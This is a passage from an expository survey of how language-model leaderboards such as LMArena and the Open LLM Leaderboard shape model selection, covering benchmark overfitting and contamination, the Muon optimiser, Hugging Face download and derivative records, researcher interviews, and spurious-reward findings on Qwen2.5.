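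The two sides also disagreed about the share of open models, but their figures are compatible. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave the true share as 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' figure, 8.9% in the current text, covers only 41 fully open models. They list another 83 open-weight models separately at 29.7%, which brings the total to 38.6%. That is close to LMArena's number, which covers a slightly different period.

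### Training on Arena's prompts

A developer who has one month's prompts from Arena already has some of the next month's, although Arena should be harder to prepare for than a fixed set of questions because visitors can ask its models anything. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates within each month eliminated about 20% of the prompts on average. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

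To find out how much such data could help, they fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights three times. Each run used the same number of steps and about 166,000 examples, but a different share of the examples came from Arena. They then tested the models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B and chose the better one.

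| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues regard this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. They also consider the gain a low estimate, because they trained only three models and didn't tune the settings.

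LMArena replied that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes, and therefore doesn't support a claim about ratings on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose Arena-Hard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models built in many different ways, and it may not hold for models trained on Arena's own data. Such models could learn to write answers that the AI judge rates more highly than people would.

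The drop on MMLU is also weak evidence of overfitting. A model can become much better at answering people's requests without improving on multiple-choice questions. Asking people who don't use Arena to compare the three models on their own tasks would have been a stronger test. If they had preferred the model trained on the most Arena data, that would have suggested it had learned something useful about requests in general.

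Arena's visitors differ from the wider public. Many are programmers, who like puzzles and mathematics. One published sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. Training on such data adapts a model to these users, even if every vote is sincere.

### Removed models

Arena regularly retires old models. Its code listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons. These included about 88% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open ones and 80% of closed ones. Most models in every group were affected, so the groups differ less than the total suggests.

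Removing models can distort the ratings because visitors' requests change over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A model that is good at Russian but was removed in 2023 could not benefit from this increase, and its old results still influence the ratings of the models it was compared with.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect with four imaginary models and two kinds of task. Model D lost 90% of its comparisons with B on the first task but won 80% on the second. Most of the first 1,000 comparisons used the first task, and most of the next 1,000 used the second. If D was removed halfway, its losses to B stayed in the record without the later wins that would have offset them. As a result, B and C ranked too high and A and D too low, even though A was never removed.

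A second danger is that the ranking splits into disconnected groups. Bradley–Terry ratings can compare two models only if a chain of opponents connects them. If no chain connects old models to new ones, the votes contain no information about how the two groups compare. Even when the groups are connected, the ratings have no finite solution if one group won every comparison with the other.

The simulation proves that removals can change a ranking, but its four models had deliberately extreme strengths and weaknesses, so it doesn't show how much removals changed the rankings of real models on Arena.

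### Arena since the audit

LMArena adopted some of the audit's recommendations. In its reply, it promised to mark retired models, and according to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it has listed them publicly since 15 June 2025. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, the resulting model's score would be labelled "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. The eventual rule is broader. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the label "preliminary" has applied since 18 September 2025 to every model tested anonymously before its release.

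Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the scores of all private variants and to limit how many each developer could test at once, for example to three. Arena's April 2026 policy does neither, and developers may still enter as many variants as the system can handle. Readers can learn from the label that a new score may partly reflect luck, but not whether the model was the best of two variants or of thirty.

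Since the audit, Arena has also become a large business. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 and announced in April 2025 that they were founding a company, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025). That September, it began selling evaluations to companies and AI laboratories. In its announcement of the service, *AI Evaluations*, LMArena promised that all models would go through the same process "with no preferential treatment".

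By June 2026 this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In October Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Its valuation in January was $1.7 billion, and Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the October round, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

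Some of the companies that Arena ranks can therefore also be its customers, and they have a reason to pay for detailed feedback before a release. Arena then has a reason to keep them satisfied, which is a conflict of interest but not evidence that any company has bought a better rank. Singh and colleagues' data ends in April 2025, five months before the paid service began, so their audit can't show whether any company has done so.

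### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which opened in 2023, used public tests. This was a weakness because entrants could run the tests themselves and try again as often as they liked.

In an early dispute over the Open LLM Leaderboard, users noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU than Meta had reported. Fourrier, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, traced the difference to competing versions of the test. The original version compared the probabilities that a model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, while the leaderboard's version compared the probabilities of the full answers. The largest LLaMA scored 63.6% with the first and 48.8% with the second. It beat Falcon 40B under the original method but lost to it under the leaderboard's, so the scoring software determined which model looked like the better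 one to build on, even though the models and questions were the same.

Entrants soon found ways to climb the leaderboard with little computation. Merging two models needs no further training, so it takes only a few minutes on an ordinary computer. In *Merge Large Language Models with mergekit* (2024), the engineer Maxime Labonne describes merging two high-scoring derivatives of Mistral 7B, one of which was itself a merge of 14 models. The resulting model, Marcoro14-7B-slerp, became the best model of its size on the leaderboard.

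A merge like this may be a real improvement, as it was for the larger Olmo 3. But people who choose parents by their rank, merge them, and then choose among the results are selecting on the same questions repeatedly. They can also spread contamination unknowingly, because the descendants of a model trained on test questions inherit part of what it memorised. Hugging Face eventually added a filter that let visitors hide merged models.

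In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all six tests on its Open LLM Leaderboard. Fourrier and colleagues gave three reasons in *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. The old tests had become too easy, with the best models near human level on several of them. Some models showed signs of contamination, because fine-tuning datasets included material from GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Some tests also contained errors.

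The new tests included harder mathematics, graduate-level science questions and instructions that a program could check, such as a required number of words. Hugging Face also rescaled every test before averaging, so that random guessing scored 0 and perfect answers scored 100. Before that, a model that guessed on a test with four options scored 25, and tests with high scores for guessing left less room for models to differ.

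New tests can remove the advantage of memorised answers, but the incentive to search for small gains remains. Yang and Chen found that gaps between neighbouring models were still almost always too small to establish which was better. Hugging Face closed the leaderboard in March 2025, after evaluating more than 13,000 models. Clémentine Fourrier, who had led the project, explained that its tests were becoming obsolete as models' abilities changed, and that the leaderboard might encourage people to improve models in directions that no longer mattered.

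Records of downloads and derivatives are better suited than the history of the rankings to showing what became of the merged models. The rankings can't show how often a model was reused, since hundreds of models may have been built from one in the middle of the table and none from one that led for a week.

### Muon, a contest winner that lasted

One public contest selected a technique that spread to much larger models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024, participants compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text in the shortest time, using the same eight graphics processors. Participants publish their code, and each normally starts from the code of the last record, so improvements build on one another.

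The first run took 45 minutes. In October 2024 Jordan cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes with a new optimiser, Muon. Most language models had used AdamW. An optimiser is the rule that turns the gradient (how the loss changes with each weight) into a change in the weights. It is part of the training procedure and therefore part of the learner.

AdamW scales the change in each weight separately. Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix and works as follows:

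1. Average the layer's gradients over recent steps to get a matrix M.
2. Split M into independent directions, each with a strength. In matrix form, M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strengths.
3. Set all the strengths to 1, which leaves UVᵀ.
4. Subtract the learning rate times UVᵀ from the weights.

In most layers, a few directions are much stronger than the rest and would otherwise dominate the change to the weights. Muon gives the weak directions the same influence as the strong ones, and *Muon* (Jordan et al., 2024) suggests that the weak directions may be rare but important for learning.

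An exact calculation of the directions would be too slow, so Muon approximates it. It first shrinks M so that no strength is above 1, and then repeats this step five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X.

Each step changes a strength s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Over five steps, a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71, while a strength of 1 ends at 0.70, so the tenfold difference between them almost disappears. The results aren't exactly 1, but the training works just as well, and graphics processors do these multiplications very quickly.

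Jordan and colleagues argue that a speedrun contest is a better test of an optimiser than an ordinary paper. Researchers who propose a new method often compare it with a poorly tuned version of the old one. In a speedrun, other people have an incentive to tune the old method and take the record back. The rules also require enough repeated runs to show that a new record isn't due to luck.

In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Moonshot tested whether Muon would help at full size, which the contest could not show. They had to add weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing too large, and scale the weight updates according to each matrix's shape. In their experiments, Muon then reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52% of the computation. Moonshot later trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, using a version of Muon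 that also limits the values inside the attention layers, because these values had tended to grow out of control.

It is less certain how large the advantage is than that it exists. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and its rivals equally carefully in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They found that Muon-type optimisers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

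Muon probably lasted because the contest measured something developers of large models also want, a lower loss for less computation, and because other teams could test the method separately from the small model that had won. Under the description-length bound, a rule that fits into a few lines of code can hardly contain memorised validation text from the contest, whereas the billions of weights in a merged model may encode answers to the test.

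### A tie on an index, a gap in real work

Muon's success at large scale was an independent check on the contest. People can check finished models in a similar way by giving them work that no leaderboard uses and grading the results themselves. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees.

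Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index, but on the hand-graded tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

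The comparison covers only one organisation's work, and another employer with different tasks and graders might find a smaller gap or the opposite order. It doesn't show that either company tuned its model to the benchmarks, because two models can reach the same average with different strengths. But a developer who selected by the index alone would have had no reason to prefer either model, even though Claude Fable 5.2 did much better on the hand-graded tasks.

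## Download records, model family trees and interviews

For open-weight models, Hugging Face keeps the records of use and reuse that leaderboards lack. It hosts more than two million models, counts their downloads and lets developers name the model they started from. These records show fairly well which models gained users and became the basis for other models. They are much weaker evidence of why, because a highly ranked model may also come in convenient sizes, have a permissive licence or already be well known.

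### Family trees

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) built family trees from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Each model has metadata, a structured list of properties such as its licence, languages and task. If a developer fine-tuned the model from another, the metadata may include a tag naming the parent. Similar tags cover merges, adapters (small sets of extra weights) and quantised copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Laufer and colleagues drew an arrow from each parent to its child. Apart from merges, no model has more than one parent, so the arrows form trees with a base model at the root.

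The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models. The base model has 18 children, 5 fine-tuned and 13 quantised. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own, but their descendants extend the tree to a fifth generation. In the deepest model families, some lines run to nearly 40 generations.

The families are extremely unequal in size. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 fine-tuning links between a parent and a child, and 119.8 million pairs of siblings. A parent with n children contributes n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a few huge families account for most of them. The average number of siblings per fine-tuned model is

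2 × 119,795,843 / 191,072 ≈ 1,254.

If every parent had ten children, this average would be nine.

Most families are also shallow. The trees contain 40,922 pairs of grandparent and grandchild, and each model has at most one grandparent, so only about 21% of fine-tuned models start from a model that was itself fine-tuned. Developers mostly start from the original base model instead of improving on each other's versions. Selection among derivatives therefore seldom builds on the model selected in the previous round, so gains have little chance to accumulate.

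The trees depend on developers filling in the tags, and they only record when one model was built from another's weights. Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B therefore count as unrelated, although one company designed both, and the trees can't show that Kimi K2 took its architecture from DeepSeek-V3. This matters because the argument about selected learners depends on who reused whose design. Laufer and colleagues suggest that future work could extract architectural details from the models' configuration files.

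### What derivatives inherit

Laufer and colleagues treated metadata as a rough equivalent of DNA. They turned each model's metadata into a list of term counts, gave rare terms more weight, and measured how similar the lists were. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, so they must have changed in similar ways. If each had changed at random, two siblings would differ by two sets of changes, while each would differ from its parent by only one.

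Licences changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child links, usually from a company's own terms, such as Google's for Gemma, to a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. Some of these changes may violate the parent's licence. Base models tend to list many languages, while their derivatives list one or a few, most often English. A parent's model card, the page that describes a model, is also about twice as long as its child's on average, and about 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

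Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressure and developers' habits cause these drifts. Software probably also contributes, since a tool that fills in the same fields for every fine-tuned model makes siblings look alike. The drifts concern only labels, so a derivative that lists just English may still handle its parent's other languages.

Test results give more direct evidence of inheritance. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, used 2,934 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard to find out whether a model's relatives help predict its scores. Their simplest method predicts a model's result on a question by averaging the results of its parents and children. A more elaborate one learns a list of numbers m for each model and x for each question, and predicts

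P(model u answers question i correctly) = σ(m_u · x_i),

where σ converts any number into a probability. During fitting, a penalty proportional to the squared distance between m_u and m_v keeps the lists of related models u and v close together.

On 200 test models of many kinds, the elaborate method's predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.58. Simple averaging reached 0.52, and a method that used a model's architecture, size and type instead of its ancestry reached only 0.26. Within the Qwen2.5-7B family, the elaborate method reached 0.72, but that test had only 18 models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. In this family, averaging the relatives predicted multi-step reasoning fairly well (0.61) but instruction following poorly (0.18), probably because fine-tuning changes instruction following much more.

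A developer who wants a good derivative therefore has a sound reason to start from a high-scoring base model. But results from a thousand derivatives of one base model count as far fewer than a thousand independent tests of how language models behave.

### From Llama to Qwen

The most popular base model has changed several times. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. They counted derivatives that named one of these models as their parent and had more than five downloads, excluding copies repackaged for personal computers.

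Models from the French company Mistral accounted for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's Llama family peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. These are shares of a growing total, so Llama's decline doesn't mean that people stopped adapting it. Qwen's dominance also affects research, because some published findings hold only for Qwen.

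Lambert and Brand compared these changes with two rankings, Arena and the benchmark index of the firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese open-weight model overtook the best American one in both rankings in late 2024. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. Lambert and Brand conclude that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because users choose the best model by default.

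The order of events fits this explanation, but the models fit it less well, because DeepSeek V3 put China ahead on Arena while Qwen gained most of the derivatives. Qwen's strength is in small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights had 32.9 million downloads, as many as all the models of six rival companies combined. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked. DeepSeek leads only among the largest models, with 47% of downloads in that class. Its flagships have hundreds of billions of weights, far too many for most people to fine-tune.

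Usage changes faster where switching is easy. OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through one standard interface, as *Demand for LLMs* (2025) explains, so they can change models without rebuilding their software. Llama's share of the text that open-weight models processed there fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. Zero here means that no Llama model was in the monthly top ten, the only models for which OpenRouter supplied data. A new model from Xiaomi reached 27% within about a month of its release. Llama still had 11% of new derivatives half a year after it disappeared from OpenRouter's top ten. People who adapt a model have training scripts and experience tied to it, which probably makes them slower to switch.

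### Adoption relative to size

Small models get far more downloads than large ones because they are cheap to run and developers use them in automatic tests. To compare models fairly, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM):

RAM = D(t) / C(t).

D(t) is a model's download count t days after its release. C(t) is the tenth-highest download count at the same age among the most popular models in its size class. Lambert and Brand use the tenth-highest count instead of an average because one very popular model can raise the average tenfold.

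For example, Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-highest figure for models with 1 to 5 billion weights was 500,000, so its RAM was 4.8. Other recent models did very differently:

| Model | Size class (billions of weights) | RAM after 7 days | Last reported RAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 100–250 | 19.2 | 20.3 (180 days) |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | 100–250 | 17.0 | 11.0 (60 days) |
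| MiniMax M2.1 | 100–250 | 4.2 | 0.8 (90 days) |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | over 250 | 5.9 | 7.4 (90 days) |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | over 250 | 1.6 | 9.6 (90 days) |

Benchmark standing was not enough to predict adoption. Chinese models held the top open-weight positions in both rankings throughout this period, but two American models had the strongest launches in the table. DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 stayed below 1 for as long as Lambert and Brand tracked them, despite the excitement about their releases.

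A high RAM can also reflect weak competition. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, while the next most popular model in its class had only 6.1 million. RAM is also a poor guide to later use. DeepSeek V3.2 started slowly but had 16 million downloads by the same date, the fourth most in its class. Other models fade after early interest. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose steeply at first and then levelled off, and suggests that newer models draw users away.

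### What a download counts

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. Lambert and Brand warn that automatic tests and bots inflate the totals, particularly for small models. The totals understate use when a company downloads a model once and serves millions of people from its own copy. They also exclude downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

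In two sets of download records from Hugging Face, the most downloaded model was not one that writes text. In the data that Laufer and colleagues collected, it was a model that detects explicit images. Friedman reports in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that in a snapshot from 9 July 2026, it was a model that converts sentences into numbers for search. That model had 9.1% of the downloads among the 3,000 most popular models, and the top hundred had 53.4%. Such models are components of larger systems, which may download them repeatedly without anyone making a new choice.

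For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) obtained more precise records from Hugging Face, covering 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day, but models from before 2023 still had a suspiciously large share of downloads. One reason is that the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, automatically test it on OPT-125M, an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. In many of their analyses, Longpre and colleagues therefore count only downloads of models that were less than a year old at the time. Automatic downloads may also explain part of GPT-2's continuing popularity.

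The way downloads are counted can change the order of the Chinese companies. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues give DeepSeek 9.6% of downloads and Qwen 4.6%, but in Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen was far ahead of DeepSeek by the end of that period. Repeated automatic downloads of small Qwen models could account for some of the difference. Repackaged copies could too, since the largest share in Longpre and colleagues' ranking, 16.4%, belongs to a group that repackages other developers' models. The available measures all show the shift from American to Chinese models, but they don't all put the Chinese companies in the same order, so Lambert and Brand's argument that they show the same trends is only partly right.

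Derivatives are better evidence of a deliberate choice than downloads, because somebody has to make and upload a new model. But they can still be misleading. Lambert and Brand attribute a June 2024 jump in Qwen's share mostly to spam that got through their filter.

### What popular models have in common

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, looked for features that distinguish popular models from unpopular ones. They recorded 31 features of 66,909 Hugging Face models, including model card length, model size and file formats. They compared the top 10% by monthly downloads with the bottom 80%, and did the same for likes.

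Popular models had longer documentation than unpopular ones, with a median of 451 words compared to 234 when ranked by downloads. They also had more code examples and more links to papers and code. Given one popular and one unpopular model, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, rated the popular one higher 86% of the time for downloads and 85% for likes. Scrambling the length of the documentation worsened these predictions more than scrambling any other feature, and model size came second for downloads.

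The study's 31 features did not include benchmark scores or ranks, so it can't show whether high scores matter more or less than documentation. The closest feature was whether the metadata reported any test results, and this differed negligibly between popular and unpopular models.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show that documentation attracts users either. Companies with well-known models have the resources to write longer pages, and authors may add to a page after a model becomes popular. The study also left out models with fewer than two likes, which removed about 93% of the models that had passed its other filters, so even its "unpopular" models had attracted more attention than most.

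An intervention gives somewhat better evidence about documentation. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), researchers at Stanford added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads tended to rise afterwards. A similar experiment would be useful for studying the effects of rank. Popularity and high rank seem to be associated with different practices. *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (2024) analysed 789 leaderboard entries and found less accountability among the high scorers, whereas the popular models that Wu and colleagues studied had more documentation.

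Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether popular models perform better. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, they examined the 500 most downloaded models for sentiment analysis, the task of classifying a text as positive, negative or neutral. The correlation between a model's download rank and its performance was at most 0.27, and on some tests it became slightly negative after the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same data.

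A low correlation doesn't prove that users choose badly. In one of their examples, a German sentiment model ranked 12th by downloads and 266th by performance on a set of English tweets, but people who download it presumably want to analyse German.

In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) made a fairer comparison by testing over 2,000 derivatives within four families, so that the models in each family needed the same compute to run. They called a model a hidden gem if it was outside the top 1% by downloads, inside the top 1% by performance, and better than every model in the popular group. They found hidden gems in every family. In the Llama 3.1 8B family, the best popular model solved 83.2% of a sample of GSM8K school mathematics problems, and a rarely downloaded one solved 96.0%.

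Some of these gains are probably overstated. Kahana and colleagues selected the best of several hundred models in each family, which favors models that scored well partly by luck (the winner's curse). For Qwen 7B, the overall gain was only 0.8 points on 2,500 questions, or about one standard error. A gain of 12.8 points in mathematics is far too large to be due to luck, but contamination could have contributed.

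More than 90% of the hidden gems had no documentation of the relevant results, so in most cases users had no score to go on. This is evidence against the idea that the market reliably finds the best model, but it's compatible with users following whatever rankings they have.

### Interviews with eight computer scientists

Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* describes leaderboards as a common way to find the best model for a task and gives the Open LLM Leaderboard as an example. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) asked eight researchers how they choose models. Three worked on language processing, two on human–computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area.

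Seven of the eight interviewees relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted. One estimated that recommendations determined 90% of their usage. Five knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. Cost mattered to five, and several kept reusing a model across projects once it was good enough. One language researcher said that colleagues still use the Llama 1 and Llama 2 architectures.

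All three language researchers said that reviewers expect a comparison with the best current models, and one called this "a tradition". The researchers in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such expectation. The expectation in language research supports part of Chemla and Nefdt's account, because it means a high rank can bring a model into later papers. But a paper can use a model for comparison without developing that model's design further. One of the language researchers even looked for topics that leaderboards cover badly, because there was more room for new work.

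Sadeghi and colleagues mainly conclude that all eight interviewees distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide. This is hard to reconcile with their findings that five barely knew of leaderboards and only three used rankings to narrow down their options. The interviewers also showed everyone examples of leaderboards, so some of the opinions may have formed during the interviews. The number of people who reported testing models by trial and error differs between the text (seven) and a figure (four).

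Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight people, too few to represent computer science. They recruited the participants through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts, and all were students or postdoctoral researchers. One researcher did all the interviews and coding. Many of the answers were about picking a chatbot or a commercial service, which is a different decision from choosing a base model to fine-tune. The participants described what they remembered doing, and nobody checked these accounts against their projects.

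The interviews also don't show where the recommendations came from. If a colleague recommends Qwen after seeing it at the top of a ranking, the ranking has influenced the person who gets the recommendation, even if that person has never looked at it.

### Whether rank is the reason

No published study appears to isolate the effect of a model's rank on its adoption. The available evidence consists of patterns that several causes could produce.

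The effect of a model's rank on its use is hard to separate from the effect of its quality. After the public version of Llama 4 did badly on Arena, Llama's use on OpenRouter collapsed. Users may have left because of the ranking, or because they tried the model and didn't like it. If people can judge quality for themselves, the best models will gain users even without a leaderboard.

Qwen's lead is probably due more to its range of sizes than to its leaderboard rank. Alibaba released 66 models in the Qwen3 series alone, including many that run on ordinary hardware. Lambert and Brand also credit Llama 3's range of sizes, along with its licence, for its earlier success. The effect of licences is less clear. Many developers replace a restrictive licence with a permissive one when they publish a derivative, so they seem to prefer permissive terms. But the restrictive terms didn't stop them from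 using the model, though companies with lawyers may be more careful.

Tooling and habit favour established models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, released in July 2024, was still the most downloaded model with 7 to 9 billion weights in May 2026. Hugging Face lets visitors sort models by downloads or likes, which makes popular models easier to find and probably more popular still. Even a brief lead on a benchmark could therefore have lasting consequences if it brought in enough users early.

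Researchers could use near-ties on leaderboards to measure how rank affects downloads and derivatives. Most adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard were too close for Yang and Chen to tell apart, so chance largely decided which ranked higher. Researchers could compare how much each model in such a pair gained after the results appeared. If the higher-ranked models consistently gained more, rank would be the likely cause, since differences in quality, size and licence should roughly cancel out over many pairs. First place should be studied separately because it gets most of the publicity.

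The data for such a study are becoming easier to obtain. Programs can now read the rankings of benchmarks hosted on Hugging Face, as Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* explains. Researchers could match these rankings with daily download counts like those that Lambert and Brand collect. They would also need to know when each score became public, because a score can't have influenced downloads that came before it was published.

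## Case studies of follow-up research on a few model families

Qwen is the most popular starting point for derivative models. By 2025, researchers who study reinforcement learning for mathematics had also settled on Qwen, because its weights were open and it scored well on mathematics benchmarks. Many tested new methods mainly or only on Qwen2.5. This made their results easy to compare, but it also meant that a large peculiarity later found in Qwen2.5 could affect all of them.

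### Random and wrong rewards

A common form of this training, called GRPO, works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, for example 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
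4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct rewards in step 2 with less and less informative ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The model solved 49.4% of them before training.

| Reward | What earns a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
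|---|---|---|
| Correct | the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority | the model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Wrong | a wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | any result written in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, but they mostly failed to improve other model families. The two OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards, and random rewards left the Llama models' scores flat or lowered them.

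Shao and colleagues also retested two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's most common answer and one that trains on a single solved problem. Both worked about as well as correct rewards on Qwen but often brought no gain on the other families, so a reader who knew only the Qwen results would have overestimated them.

Part of the gain came from Qwen2.5-Math's habit of writing a Python program and then predicting its output, although the model had no way to run code. It did this in 65% of its answers, and was right in 60.9% of those and 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without training, but lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points. The habit doesn't help every Qwen model either. The general-purpose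 Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its answers but did better without it.

Code can't be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers withheld rewards from answers containing Python, rewarding format stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before.

### Leaked test questions

Another explanation is that the test was in Qwen2.5's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems from May 2025, which are newer than Qwen2.5, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem.

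Some of Shao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points and correct ones by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than all the models they tested, the uninformative rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. But each AIME set has only 30 problems, so these figures are imprecise.

Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic, which could not have leaked. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and reversed rewards quickly ruined it. They conclude that leaked questions, not mathematical skill, explain the gains on MATH-500. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than they suggest, because long calculations with decimals differ from MATH problems in more ways than being new, and because they also changed the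 reward to give partial credit for close answers.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They copied internal values from a version trained with uninformative rewards into the original model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this reproduced. The results suggested that recall starts in layers 18 to 20. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons there raised or lowered the score on leaked tests. They did not find this pattern in Llama.

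This is good evidence that memorisation contributes to the gains. But Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they wanted to show. They also found signs that the newer Qwen3-8B had memorised test questions, so moving to the next Qwen generation doesn't solve the problem.

### What researchers had settled by late 2026

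Some of Qwen's gain from training with random rewards may only make up for a poor starting prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the team that ran the random-reward experiment, reports that using an irrelevant text as the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% compared with Qwen's default prompt. Wu and colleagues likewise found that Qwen's base models did much worse with the official chat format than without it.

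This still doesn't explain how random rewards can push a model in a useful direction. Shao and colleagues suspect clipping, the part of GRPO that keeps training stable by no longer rewarding increases in a token's probability once it is about 20% above its earlier value. Random rewards push each token up and down equally often, but clipping removes some of the upward pushes. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6, whereas a token at 0.85 never reaches it, because its limit would be 1.02. Training therefore favours whatever the model already does most often, such as writing code or repeating a memorised answer.

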